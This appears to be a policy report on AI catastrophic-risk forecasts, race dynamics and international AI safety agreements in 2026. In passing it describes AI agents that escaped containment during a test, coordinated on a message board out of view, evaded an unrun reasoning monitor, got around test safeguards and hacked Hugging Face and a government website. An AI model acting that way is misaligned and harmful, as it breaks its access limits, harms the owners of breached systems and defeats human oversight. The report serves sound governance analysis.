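People who think time is short often give numerical estimates, as Christiano and Irving do. Common Dreams quotes another estimate from Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic researcher, and Joop's Dutch commentary *Als AI één kans op vijf heeft om ons te vernietigen* includes one from Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks.

| Forecaster | Event | Period | Estimate |
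|---|---|---|---|
| Christiano, September 2026 | Catastrophic loss of control | One year | 4% |
| Christiano, September 2026 | Catastrophic loss of control | Three years | 15% |
| Christiano, November 2026 | Loss of control | One year | Nearer 10% than 1% |
| Christiano, November 2026 | Superintelligence, if developers do not slow down | One year | About 33% |
| Christiano, November 2026 | AI takeover, if developers go as fast as they can | Not stated | About 50% |
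| Hubinger | AI kills everyone | Ten years | More than 10% |
| Irving | Everyone dies because of smarter-than-human AI | Not stated | About 50% |
| Hinton | AI ends humanity | Thirty years | 10–20% |

These numbers describe different events over different periods. Hubinger was talking about the death of everyone, and people could lose control without that happening. So Hubinger was not necessarily four times as optimistic as Christiano was in September, even though 10 percent over a decade, spread evenly, is about 1 percent a year.

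Christiano's September figures imply that he expected the danger to grow. A constant risk of 4 percent a year would add up to only 11.5 percent over three years, so his figure of 15 percent requires about 6 percent in each of the last two. By November his one-year figure had more than doubled. He had seen new evidence about mathematics and Anthropic's pace, but an estimate that changes this quickly is a poor basis for precise planning. He says he has no quantitative model and no comparable past events to count, so any figure is a subjective opinion. Irving also disclaims precision.

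The forecasts also depend on what people do. Christiano's 50/50 estimate applies only if developers build AI as quickly and easily as they can, and he expects them to be slower. If slower development is less risky, people can still benefit from choosing it.

Some sceptics reject the idea that AI threatens human survival. In Mounk's *Jerry Kaplan on Why AI Won’t Kill Us All*, Kaplan, who teaches at Stanford, puts extinction by AI in the same class as an alien landing and calls it a made-up risk that people take seriously mainly because of science fiction. Science fiction may be where many people got the idea, but researchers have since seen reward hacking and unauthorised attacks in real systems. Cyprus Mail's *Not AI doom* (2026) argues more moderately that extinction is very unlikely but that slowing down is wise anyway, because AI could easily cause smaller catastrophes.

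### Models that nobody can recall

Some argue that even if governments managed to regulate the leading developers, this would gain them only a few months, because open-weight models are close behind and cheaper training soon lets others build their own.

In December 2026, Sebastian Raschka, an engineer who studies language models, measured how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones. For each open-weight model, he looked for the earliest publicly available closed model that scored at least as well. The best open-weight model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 337, which Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier, according to HeadTopics' *中国企業主導のオープンソースAI、プロプライエタリ型と性能差は？* (2026). Lags at release were mostly two to six months, including 71 days for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B and 175 days for Amazon's Ergo. Epoch AI puts the average lag at three months.

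The true gap is probably wider. *How far behind are open models?* compared models on 17 benchmarks and found a lag of four to six months on public tests but eight to ten on private ones. Developers can train on public test questions, deliberately or by accident, so the private tests are the better guide. Measuring the lag from public release also leaves out the time a company keeps a model to itself. Anthropic withheld Mythos from wide release in April 2026 because of its hacking ability.

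Many people who download a leading model cannot run it. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser and campaigns for open models, lists at least 64 AI chips for running Kimi K3, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*. The best open model that fits on a single server scores 10 points lower than the best overall, and the best that fits on a single chip scores 23 points lower. The hardware requirements keep the strongest models away from hobbyists, but not from companies, governments or anyone who can rent the hardware.

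The second part of the argument concerns efficiency. Ho and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, estimated that algorithms become about six times as efficient each year. A result that took 10^26 operations then takes, after *t* years,

10^26 / 6^t

operations. After three years that is 10^26 / 216, or about 5 × 10^23. Because the estimate is uncertain, the table also shows a rate of threefold a year.

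| Years from now | Operations needed at sixfold a year | Operations needed at threefold a year |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10^26 | 10^26 |
| 1 | 1.7 × 10^25 | 3.3 × 10^25 |
| 3 | 4.6 × 10^23 | 3.7 × 10^24 |
| 5 | 1.3 × 10^22 | 4.1 × 10^23 |

At the slower rate, the compute needed for a given ability takes about five years to fall as far as it would in three at the faster rate. At either rate, a legal threshold of 10^26 operations, as in California's SB 53, soon fails to cover new models as capable as those it was written for. The price of using AI has also fallen. Mozilla found that GPT-4-level performance cost about $20 per million tokens three years ago and costs about $0.40 now, according to Business Standard's *Open models match closed AI, but deployment remains real hurdle*. The price fell by a factor of about 3.7 a year, partly because of price competition.

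Better algorithms also help the leaders. A developer that still uses 10^26 operations three years from now will get what would take about 2 × 10^28 today. The spread of AI abilities is therefore most worrying for those that are dangerous at a fixed level, such as writing malicious code, because reaching that level takes less computing power every year, whatever the leaders do. But the first developers to reach superintelligence will probably be few and will need enormous amounts of computing power. Miotti thinks that this could change within a few years, and that the necessary resources could become too small for anyone to monitor.

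Theft could let others catch up much sooner. Christiano worries that if a company built a dangerous model and paused, someone would steal the model or the techniques behind it. Mowshowitz thinks it is impossible to protect a model from a hostile state while it runs on several companies' cloud services around the world, but that there is at least some chance of protecting an unreleased one.

Wars might make the spread of capable models more dangerous. In *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk*, Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang (2026) suggest that groups fighting a small war might rush to deploy a poorly aligned system, or give it jobs that officials would normally do. They call this the most speculative part of their study, and it could happen only if such groups obtained very capable models.

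### The race between rivals

Even people who want to slow down may be afraid to do so alone. Coxon, the engineer who resigned from Anthropic, said worried developers fear a competitor would forge ahead. President Trump said in September that the US would be in a very bad position "if we don't win AI". Reason's *How to Make Sure AI Doesn't Spy on Us* (2026) argues that a moratorium would give America's rivals a dangerous advantage. In the Korea JoongAng Daily, Oh Se-jung, a physicist and former president of Seoul National University, calls the situation a prisoner's dilemma.

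A game with invented numbers shows what he means. Two countries, A and B, each choose whether to pace their AI development or to race. The first number in each cell is what A gets, and the second is what B gets.

| | B paces | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A paces** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **A races** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B paces, A gets 4 by racing and 3 by pacing. If B races, A gets 1 by racing and 0 by pacing. A therefore does better by racing, whatever B does, and the same is true for B. So both race and get 1 each, although each would have got 3 if both had paced.

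But these numbers don't include the danger of the race itself. Suppose that if one or both countries race, each country faces an expected loss of 2 from a possible catastrophe.

| | B paces | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A paces** | 3, 3 | −2, 2 |
| **A races** | 2, −2 | −1, −1 |

Now if B paces, A gets 3 by pacing and 2 by racing, so it paces too. Once both are pacing, neither gains by switching to racing. Unfortunately, mutual racing is also stable. If B races, A gets −1 by racing and −2 by pacing, so it keeps racing.

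Which of these happens depends on what each country believes. Let *p* be the chance, in A's view, that B will pace, and let *c* be the expected cost of catastrophe. Pacing gives A an average of 3p − c(1 − p), and racing gives it (4 − c)p + (1 − c)(1 − p). Pacing is the better choice when

p × c > 1

If the cost is 2, A should pace when it thinks B is more than 50 percent likely to do the same. If the cost is 4, the threshold falls to 25 percent. If the cost is below 1, A should race even if it is certain that B will pace.

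Both countries have to take the danger seriously. A government that puts the expected harm at 0.5 will race regardless, and a rival that knows this will race too, however frightened it is. Trump's remark could reflect either a low estimate of the danger or doubt that China would slow down. Better evidence of the danger would help correct a low estimate, and a way to check on China would help with the doubt. Bengio, co-chair of the UN panel, has the second game in mind when he says in Transformer's *Yoshua Bengio* that an agreement is in each country's rational interest, as it was with nuclear risks. Treaty designs can also make racing alone less rewarding. In the plan Kokotajlo describes in 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*, each side could destroy computing power that the other had added under the deal.

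The game assumes that one racer is as dangerous as two. If a lone racer instead brings an expected loss of only 0.5, A prefers to race when B paces, since 3.5 is more than 3, and to pace when B races, since −0.5 is more than −1. Each country then wants the other to hold back. A government that trusts its own companies more than foreign ones will probably see things this way, and it may use negotiations to try to secure a lead.

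Real countries also choose repeatedly, and can respond when a rival speeds up. A country with a comfortable lead risks little by slowing down for a few months. Mowshowitz thinks people worry far too much about rivals overtaking American companies during a pause, and he considers theft the greater danger. The argument from rivalry therefore explains why a race is hard to stop, but it does not show that the race is inevitable.

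### Handing over decisions

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al., 2025) argues that people could lose control without any AI system seizing it. Economies and governments serve people partly because they depend on them as workers, taxpayers and soldiers. As AI systems take over these roles, institutions need people less, and people lose much of their influence over them. Competition also favours replacing people, because keeping them in charge will often make an organisation slower and more expensive to run. Changes in one institution also weaken the others. For instance, a company that no longer needs many workers can use its wealth to lobby for laws that suit it.

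This is passive loss of control across a whole society, so better alignment alone would not prevent it.

The people who use AI most show early signs of dependence. OpenAI asked 101 of its research staff what they would give up to keep their coding agents for three months. In separate questions, the median answers were 30 percent of their team's computing power and 40 percent of their team's staff. The questions were hypothetical, and the researchers could presumably still work without agents, but they would clearly resist having to.

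Patel, in *The most important question nobody's asking about AI*, expects AI to make up 99 percent of the workforce in government, the military and business within 20 years. He points out that organisations cannot simply turn off a technology they use to build and maintain all their other products, and that no military can let a supplier keep an off switch for something its operations rely on. This is sensible for a military, but it suggests that customers will resist off switches as society's need for them grows.

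Common Dreams' *In Praise of the Typewriter* describes recent failures of air travel systems and Microsoft services as a warning. Nobody blamed AI directly, but the outages showed how much people depend on old code that hardly anyone can read. AI systems are now adding new code that few people fully understand.

The weakest premise is that institutions will be unable to take decisions back from AI systems. How long they can still do this depends largely on how quickly they lose people with the necessary skills. Suppose a hospital lets a program schedule its operations and stops training people to do it, and that a tenth of the staff who can do it leave each year. After seven years, 48 percent would remain. Taking the job back would be expensive but possible. If the hospital trained a few replacements and had them draw up the schedule by hand for one week a year, it could keep that option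 indefinitely.

It is less certain that institutions will pay for such precautions, since a competitor that skipped them would save money. Regulators could remove that disadvantage by requiring everyone to take them. Some people in the industry also object to the handover itself. According to The Harvard Salient's *Dean Ball and the “Human Chauvinism” Trap of AI*, Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, criticised what he called a "Silent Consensus" that the best outcome is for AI to make most decisions on people's behalf.

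Of the five arguments, this one gives people the most time, but the process may also be the hardest to notice because no single decision to hand something over seems decisive.

### Reasons for thinking there is still time

Training a frontier model still requires chips that very few companies can make. Miotti notes that TSMC in Taiwan manufactures almost all of the most advanced AI chips, using machines from a single Dutch company, ASML. The UN panel reports that the United States has 75 percent of the computing power in the world's 500 leading AI supercomputers and China has 15 percent. An agreement between those two governments could therefore cover about nine tenths of that computing power. According to The Next Web (2026), the panel's view is that there is still time to establish effective global oversight, but perhaps not much.

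The efficiency estimate gives a rough idea of how much time this concentration would provide. If the United States and China stopped and everyone else continued, the others would start with about a ninth as much computing power. If algorithms kept becoming six times as efficient each year, they would make up for that gap in about 15 months, which is not long. But much of the improvement comes from the leading companies, so the others would take longer to catch up if those companies also slowed their research on algorithms, as Christiano recommends.

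Oh also mentions some encouraging precedents: arms-control talks, the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, and a voluntary halt by geneticists in the 1970s that led to safety guidelines many laboratories still follow. But he sees limits to both the nuclear and genetic examples. Nuclear weapons need large government facilities that are fairly easy to watch, whereas private companies develop most AI in smaller data centres. Genetic engineering had little commercial value when the scientists stopped, but AI has a great deal.

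The United States and the Soviet Union accumulated enough nuclear warheads to destroy humanity many times over, and the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty opened for signature only in 1968, 23 years after the first bombs. Restraint came too late to prevent an arms race, but it still helped prevent a nuclear war. There may not be time for such a long delay with AI, because its abilities change within months.

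Common Dreams' *Those Who Build the Doomsday Machines* draws a different lesson from the Manhattan Project, which is that scientists have considerable influence over how people use their work. Coxon's resignation gives this some support. He published his warning on 8 September 2026, and four days later his former boss, Amodei, called for slower development, although Amodei may already have been planning to.

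Ben Rhodes, a former deputy national security adviser to President Obama, argued in September 2026 that fatalism about AI serves those who profit from it. People who believe that nothing can be done will not demand regulation. In Hedges' *The Rise and Fall of the Artificial State (w/ Jill Lepore)*, the historian Jill Lepore says that there is still time to change course. The science writer Philip Ball is suspicious of the alarm itself. In *We’re all going to die, but not from AI*, he says that the industry has imposed the story that AI could destroy humanity.

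None of this proves the fatalists wrong, but believing that a race is inevitable can help cause one. With an expected loss from catastrophe of 2, a government that thinks its rival is 60 percent likely to pace should pace too, while one that puts the likelihood at 40 percent should race. If both governments believe a race is inevitable, they will race, even though each would rather not.

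## What have governments and companies agreed so far?

A government is more likely to slow its AI companies down if it expects its rival to do the same. A binding agreement would give it reason to expect that, but by early December 2026 the United States and China had not made one. They had agreed to warn each other about serious AI incidents and to keep people involved in military decisions. Other governments and the leading companies have signed more detailed agreements, almost all of them voluntary.

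The table runs from texts with legal force to a request that no government has yet met.

| Text | Kind | Who has joined | Unintended objectives or misuse? | If someone breaks it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and California's SB 53 | Law | Binds the developers it covers | Both | Fines |
| US–China alert channel, September 2026 | Agreement between two leaders | United States and China | Serious incidents; no public threshold | No announced consequence |
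| Norway–Finland call, 21 September | Signed declaration | 32 countries and the European Commission | Mainly unintended behaviour | No penalty |
| Paris Call, 9 November | Signed declaration | 18 national leaders and 11 AI leaders | Both | No penalty |
| White House accord, 29 September | Voluntary promise | Six US companies | Both | No penalty |
| Guterres's request, 23 November | Call for action | No government commitments yet | Both | Nothing to break yet |

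California can fine a developer up to $1 million per violation. Under the EU's AI Act, fines for developers of general-purpose models can reach 3 percent of worldwide annual sales, or $300 million for a company that sells $10 billion a year.

In 2024 the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation with 46 member countries, opened a treaty called the Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence for signature. The treaty concerns human rights, democracy and the rule of law, and each country can choose how to apply it to private companies, so it does little to constrain developers training frontier models.

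### From Bletchley to New Delhi

Britain held the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023. The EU and 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed a non-binding declaration that named deliberate misuse and unintended loss of control as risks. In Seoul the following May, 16 companies promised to publish safety frameworks, and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below certain limits. Each company set its own limits, and nobody was assigned to check them.

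The consensus broke at the Paris summit in February 2025. According to the Lithuanian report *Paryžiaus viršūnių susitikime dėl DI raginama kurti atvirą ir etišką dirbtinį intelektą* from tv3.lt, 61 countries including China signed a statement in favour of open, ethical and safe AI, but the United States and Britain did not. Vice President JD Vance criticised excessive regulation at the summit. The series, originally called the AI Safety Summit, had been renamed the AI Impact Summit by its February 2026 meeting in New Delhi.

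The incidents of that summer brought attention back to safety. At the UN General Assembly in September, 135 leaders raised concerns about AI, up from three in 2017, according to Global Issues' *Bridgetown AI summit to tackle safety as risks outpace capacity to respond* (2026).

### Two declarations

Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, launched *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* on 21 September 2026 with Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre. It cites recent cases of AI systems getting around test safeguards and breaking into real systems. It asks companies to introduce mandatory testing before deployment and to give qualified outsiders enough access to assess the risks. It also asks governments to coordinate standards and share reports of serious incidents, and UN members to explore an international institution that could set standards, enable verification and convene states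 "when capability thresholds are crossed".

Leaders of 20 countries and Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, signed at the launch. By November the total had reached 32 countries and the Commission, according to Head Topics' *UN Secretary-General to Host AI Safety Summit in Barbados*. The United States, China, Britain and France were not among the first signers, according to Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026). Nobody has yet defined the thresholds. The EU already has binding rules of its own, and von der Leyen's signature means the Commission also supports exploring an international institution.

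Testing before deployment would not have prevented the attack on Hugging Face, because OpenAI's agents carried it out during such a test. Sharing incident reports would have been more useful. 444's Hungarian report *A nagy AI-cégek figyelmeztették a világ vezetői hatalmait* (2026) says that one of OpenAI's agents also broke into an Australian government website. OpenAI told the Australian government months later, in a message to a general email address. Australia's prime minister was one of the first to sign the call.

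On 9 November, President Emmanuel Macron got companies and governments to sign the Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026). ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas* (2026) reports that developers promised to publish the known capabilities, limits and risks of their models, help independent experts evaluate them, and build in ways to interrupt them. Governments plan confidential channels for whistleblowers and promise to clarify who is liable for large-scale damage, including cross-border damage. Evaluations will focus particularly on loss of control and on misuse for hacking or for nuclear, radiological, biological and chemical weapons. The signers also agreed to put non-sensitive results in a public repository.

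*AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that six countries and ten companies signed the call at first, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and the French company Mistral. The United States, China, Google and Meta were not among them, although the US Treasury secretary had attended the meeting. Two weeks later, Macron counted 18 heads of state and government and 11 AI leaders, according to dpa-AFX's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global AI Safety Framework*.

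CeSIA, a French AI safety group, says the Paris Call is too weak, and this seems right. The signers accept outside testing only "where appropriate", and they set no deadlines or common limits on risk. *International security of the AI* (Libnanews, 2026) notes that the Élysée's announcement also mentions no sanctions. Macron has since argued that companies should have to accept the principles before they can sell in a market. Being shut out would be a real penalty, since few companies would give up Europe. But a regulator could not fairly exclude a company for breaking a promise this vague, so governments would first have to make the text much more precise.

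### The White House accord

President Trump prefers companies to regulate themselves. On 29 September he and the heads or senior executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a two-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. That day Trump also ordered federal agencies to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, so despite its title the accord is about today's frontier models.

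Each company promised four layers of checks:

- internal controls on its models during training and deployment;
- an internal team to make sure that the controls and monitoring work;
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator;
- an independent committee of the board, which receives the reports and sees that the company fixes any problems.

The controls cover misuse, such as help with chemical or biological weapons. They also cover unintended objectives, because companies must ensure their models "do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways" (quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*, 2026).

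OpenAI's conduct in the summer is a fair test of these promises. A team responsible for checking the monitoring might well have noticed that nobody was running the company's reasoning monitor on the ExploitGym tests. But the on-call staff who found the agents' message board in June could still have let the test continue, because the signers agreed to fix problems but did not agree on when a company must stop.

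The auditor's findings go to the company's own board, and the accord creates no new legal requirements. Trump called it "morally binding" and suggested that about ten people would oversee it, according to *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026). The promises may still have some legal force, because the Federal Trade Commission can act against companies that deceive consumers, including by breaking public promises. But the president appoints the commissioners, so in practice this administration would be enforcing its own accord.

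Microsoft's chief executive and Amazon's founder also attended the White House lunch, according to the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026), but neither company is among the six signers. The signers accept that it may make sense to turn the accord's steps into law over time.

### The United Nations

The UN has two new bodies for AI, and neither makes binding rules. One is the scientific panel that assessed the Hugging Face attack. It dates from 2025 and followed an advisory group that Secretary-General António Guterres had set up in 2023. The other is the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, where governments can discuss the panel's findings. It first met in Geneva in July 2026. According to Guterres, 111 of the participating countries had never taken part in a debate on AI before, as Berliner Zeitung's *Größter Machttransfer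 in der Geschichte der Menschheit* reports. Finlay (2026), in *We co-led the UN’s dialogue on safe and secure AI*, argues that a roadmap for dealing with the risks already exists.

The Security Council can bind every UN member, but any of its five permanent members, including the United States and China, can veto a resolution. On 23 September, at a session France had called, the council heard from the chief executives of OpenAI and Anthropic and a co-founder of Hugging Face. The session was a briefing and imposed no new duties. *AI leaders to brief UN*, a Reuters report in The Straits Times, quotes a European diplomat who said that the main aim was to draw attention to the practical risks of losing control of AI, and that the key question was whether algorithms interacting with each other could one day trigger a war. Britain's foreign secretary, Ed Miliband, told the council that governments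 could not leave the protection of the public to technology companies.

Two months later, on 23 November, Guterres closed a summit on AI safety in Bridgetown, Barbados, by asking governments to develop within a year a multilateral framework for managing AI risks, with credible and independent oversight. He also wants independent evaluation of powerful systems and more openness about serious incidents and near misses, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). The next day he told the Security Council that AI companies should be accountable in the same way as the makers of aircraft and medicines, as Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026) reports.

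The framework would probably not be binding. The UN's technology envoy, Amandeep Singh Gill, describes it as a structure within which countries can build their own safety institutions, not a treaty or regulation. Guterres likewise wants national approaches to be compatible rather than identical. Without a treaty, an overseer could publish its findings but could not force a company or country to grant it access.

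A year is also short by UN standards. Governments recently extended their Geneva talks on autonomous weapons, which Guterres wants to ban, until 2028. His term ends in December, according to allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026), so he will not be in office to press the case. *Berliner Zeitung* found no evidence of commitments from Washington or Beijing.

### Talks between Washington and Beijing

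Trump told the UN General Assembly on 22 September that he "rejects any attempt to construct a globalist scheme to control" AI. He added that the United States was far ahead of China and would stay ahead. He again opposed global regulation at a meeting of Asia-Pacific leaders in Shenzhen on 19 November, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026).

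His science adviser, Michael Kratsios, gave the Security Council a more substantial reason. He said nobody can effectively regulate a technology they do not yet fully understand. He wants each government to build its own expertise and share best practices with others, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *AI chiefs press UN for global safety rules* (2026). This is a reasonable argument against detailed technical rules, which might be out of date within months. It is a much weaker argument against outside testing and incident reports, because governments need both to understand the technology.

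China sounds more willing. At the same session, its ambassador, Fu Cong, called for stronger regulatory frameworks, emergency response mechanisms and cross-border cooperation. President Xi Jinping told Trump in Shenzhen that the two countries should ensure that AI "always remains under human control", according to the Chinese state newspaper Global Times in *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). China also has binding domestic rules, including one that requires companies to label AI-generated content.

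But China was not among the first signers of either declaration in the autumn of 2026. Its government also rejects a slowdown, which is unsurprising because one that held both countries at their present level would leave China in second place. Xi's statements about human control commit China to very little by comparison.

Ahead of talks between Trump and Xi in Washington, the US and China proposed a system for flagging AI incidents that threaten national security (Sedensky, *U.S. and China propose AI risk notification mechanism ahead of Trump-Xi talks*, 2026). At the talks, the two leaders agreed to set up an AI safety channel (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, 2026). On 10 November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he also expected the two countries to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay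 clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026).

A week later, officials had not said publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* reports that the Shenzhen meeting brought a promise of more cooperation on AI but no major breakthrough. Days before the meeting, the US Commerce Department had restricted remote access to advanced chips, a move China opposed. The two presidents will probably meet again in December at the G20 summit in Miami.

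After Shenzhen, Bessent also announced that Trump and Xi had agreed that people should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). In 2024, President Biden and Xi had agreed that people should keep control over the use of nuclear weapons. The new understanding covers far more decisions, but "involved" is a weaker word than "control", because an officer who approves a list of targets in a few seconds is still involved.

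An alert channel could be very valuable in a crisis. Suppose AI agents from an American laboratory escape during a test and break into a Chinese power company. Without a warning, Beijing might mistake this for an attack by the US government. A channel would do much less about the race, because the two governments would use it to report accidents and wouldn't learn from it whether the other side is slowing down. Nothing they have announced would make either much more confident that the other will hold back.

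### Countries without frontier companies

Most countries will never train a frontier model, but AI agents can still attack their banks and ministries. Gill pointed out that high-income countries have 500 teams for responding to computer incidents, while low-income countries have six.

Mia Mottley, the prime minister of Barbados, made two demands at the Bridgetown summit. She said that if an AI laboratory's agent hacks a Barbadian bank, the laboratory should pay. She also said that a government that buys an AI system should have the right to shut it off, as a condition of the purchase. Barbados could use that right only on systems it had bought, so it would need the liability rule for an agent launched in California. A small country acting alone would struggle to get a large company to accept either demand. Countries that adopted the same conditions together, as Macron suggests for the Paris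 Call, would have more bargaining power.

Many of these governments also worry about missing out on AI's benefits. The Bridgetown summit's call to action asks governments, companies and foundations to invest in AI capacity in the Global South, and participants proposed regional pools of chips that countries could share. Guterres wants initial pledges of about $3 billion for a fund, but the summit's declaration names no donors. A member of the UN panel told the summit that models perform considerably worse in African languages and Caribbean creoles. This affects safety as well as access, because tests done only in English may miss faults in other languages.

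### Can companies slow down together?

On 18 September, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Elon Musk's SpaceXAI. They claimed that the companies' leaders had made an illegal agreement among competitors by publicly supporting slower AI development, the Associated Press reported. Anthropic's Dario Amodei had asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver so that companies could discuss safety, while OpenAI's Sam Altman had said that safety work need not wait for one.

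US antitrust law forbids competitors to agree to restrict what they produce. Public statements that coincide don't prove an agreement, and companies may jointly ask the government for regulation even if it would reduce competition. The subscribers may therefore struggle to win. But the law would be a serious obstacle to a private pact to stop training larger models, and a court might reject the pact even if its purpose was safety. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected a claim by an association of engineers that its ban on competitive bidding was legal because it protected public safety. Plaintiffs who win antitrust cases can also collect three times their losses, which makes company lawyers cautious.

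In November the US Chamber of Commerce, a business group, published antitrust experts' views on the question. Most of the experts opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. Guidance could reassure companies that they may share test methods and incident reports, or hold the regular meetings on safety standards that the White House accord's signers agreed to. It would not make a joint halt legal. Each company can still slow down alone, as OpenAI did in the summer. A law that required all of them to slow down would remove the antitrust problem, because they would be obeying the government instead of making a deal with each other.

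### The next Congress

Such a law became somewhat more likely in November, when Democrats won both houses of Congress by wide margins. They take control in January 2027. The law firm WilmerHale expects AI to top the new Congress's agenda, with hearings and subpoenas. These may matter most at first, because a committee can demand a company's internal records without the president's consent. Legislation is harder because it would still need Trump's signature or a two-thirds majority in both houses, though strong laws on AI are much more likely than before, according to Transformer's analysis of the election.

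Some legislators want to go much further than the accord. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar have a bill to ban superintelligence, and in Britain the Labour MP Alex Sobel has proposed another. Neither is law. A working ban would prevent both unintended objectives and misuse in superintelligent systems, because nobody would have such a system. The drafters would have to define superintelligence so that a regulator could recognise it before anyone had built it. In the United States, they would also have to distinguish it from chatbots, all of which federal agencies now call "super intelligence" on Trump's orders.

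## What would a first global agreement have to contain?

Guterres has asked governments for a framework on AI risks by November 2027 but has left them to decide most of its contents. The minimum contents are easier to work out by starting with the hardest promise and identifying what else that promise requires.

A minimal agreement would contain a promise to stop work on any model that becomes too dangerous, a shared definition of which models that covers, a common body of evidence, a few red lines and a duty to report incidents. Suppose the United States and China signed only the promise, and a year later China complained about an American model. The US government could answer that the promise doesn't cover a model nobody has released, that its own experts consider the model safe, that the two sides never agreed how much danger is too much, or that nothing has happened. Each of the other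 four terms would remove one of these answers.

Rules on jobs, copyright and deepfakes can wait for a later text, because none of the five parts depends on them.

### What the agreement covers

Governments have to agree on which developers have duties and which events trigger them, but not on what counts as permanent loss of control. Events are easier to recognise if the agreement describes conduct, such as an agent bypassing a limit on its access or using someone else's computers without permission.

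The agreement should also cover near misses. The OECD's public database entry *OpenAI AI Agent Escapes Containment, Hacks Hugging Face in Multi-Day Breach* (2026) classes the July attack as an "incident" because it had already done harm. The database uses "hazard" for events that have only created a risk. An agreement limited to incidents would have left out everything OpenAI's agents did in May and June.

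A first agreement would have to cover models that a company uses only internally, since most of the agents in the attack ran on one. It would also have to cover the tools and permissions around a model, because a model that is harmless in a chat window may be dangerous once it has a company's passwords. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI found that the governance challenge is moving from models to agents.

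A fixed threshold of training compute would become outdated, because better algorithms keep reducing the compute needed for a given ability. If governments kept lowering the threshold to match, it might soon cover many small developers. Governments could instead cover any developer whose best model scores within a set distance of the frontier on common tests. That would keep the number of covered companies small, but it would miss older abilities that remain dangerous as they spread. This gap is probably acceptable in a first agreement, because the developers nearest the frontier will encounter most new dangers first.

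A first agreement would have to name the technology carefully. Trump and Xi agreed in September to say "super intelligence" instead of AI, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026). If the new term simply replaces "AI", a treaty on "super intelligence" would, read literally, cover even simple AI systems such as spam filters.

### Evidence that both sides accept

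A government that underestimates the danger will race no matter what its rival does, so the two sides need some agreement on the facts. The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI is the obvious candidate to provide a basis for it. Fudan University, in Shanghai, describes the panel's job as turning scattered research into a factual baseline for all countries, and the panel's *Preliminary Report* (2026) lists both Chinese and American scientists as members.

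Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026) argue in *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report* that the panel has not yet earned that role. The panel names its donors but not how much each gave, and it has published no declarations of its members' interests. It is supposed to document disagreement, yet its report notes only that no member endorses every point. The report also relies heavily on evidence from developers, despite warning that developers assess themselves. Tucker and colleagues don't claim that anyone has captured the panel, and it could fix most of these problems by publishing more.

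A harder choice is whether governments should approve the panel's findings. Governments approve the main summary of the UN's climate panel line by line. This can weaken the wording, but a government that has approved a sentence cannot easily disown it. Line-by-line approval would probably take too long for AI, because the facts change within months. It would be better to let the scientists publish without government approval, including any dissenting opinions, and have governments negotiate only over how to respond.

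An agreement would also have to provide for investigations of serious incidents. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* points out that METR's review of the Hugging Face attack was brief, covered specific questions, and was never meant to be a full investigation of the causes. An agreement could let investigators choose their own questions and dates.

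### A few red lines

A red line is a capability, behaviour or use that the parties commit never to allow. In September 2025 more than 200 public figures signed the Global Call for AI Red Lines, which asked governments to agree on such limits, with robust enforcement, by the end of 2026, but left the choice of limits to them. Maria Ressa, the journalist who announced the call at the UN, now co-chairs the UN panel.

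In March 2024, scientists at the Beijing meeting of the International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of meetings between Chinese and Western researchers, proposed five red lines. No AI system should copy or improve itself without explicit human approval, seek undue power, help people build weapons of mass destruction, carry out cyberattacks that cause serious financial loss or equivalent harm, or consistently mislead its makers about whether it could do any of these things.

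The July cyberattack by AI agents probably did not cross this list's line on cyberattacks, because the reported damage was limited. As with California's law, the problem is that the line depends on how much harm follows. Also, a company that approves every round of automated research never crosses the line on self-improvement, however little its staff understand what they approve.

A first agreement should set limits that both governments would lose by crossing, and investigators should be able to recognise a violation before it does much harm. Four limits seem to meet both conditions.

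- No AI system decides to use nuclear weapons. The United States and China agreed on this in 2024, and other nuclear powers could join them.
- No agent breaks into computers unless a person has ordered it to. Governments won't give up their own hacking, but none of them gains from attacks that nobody ordered.
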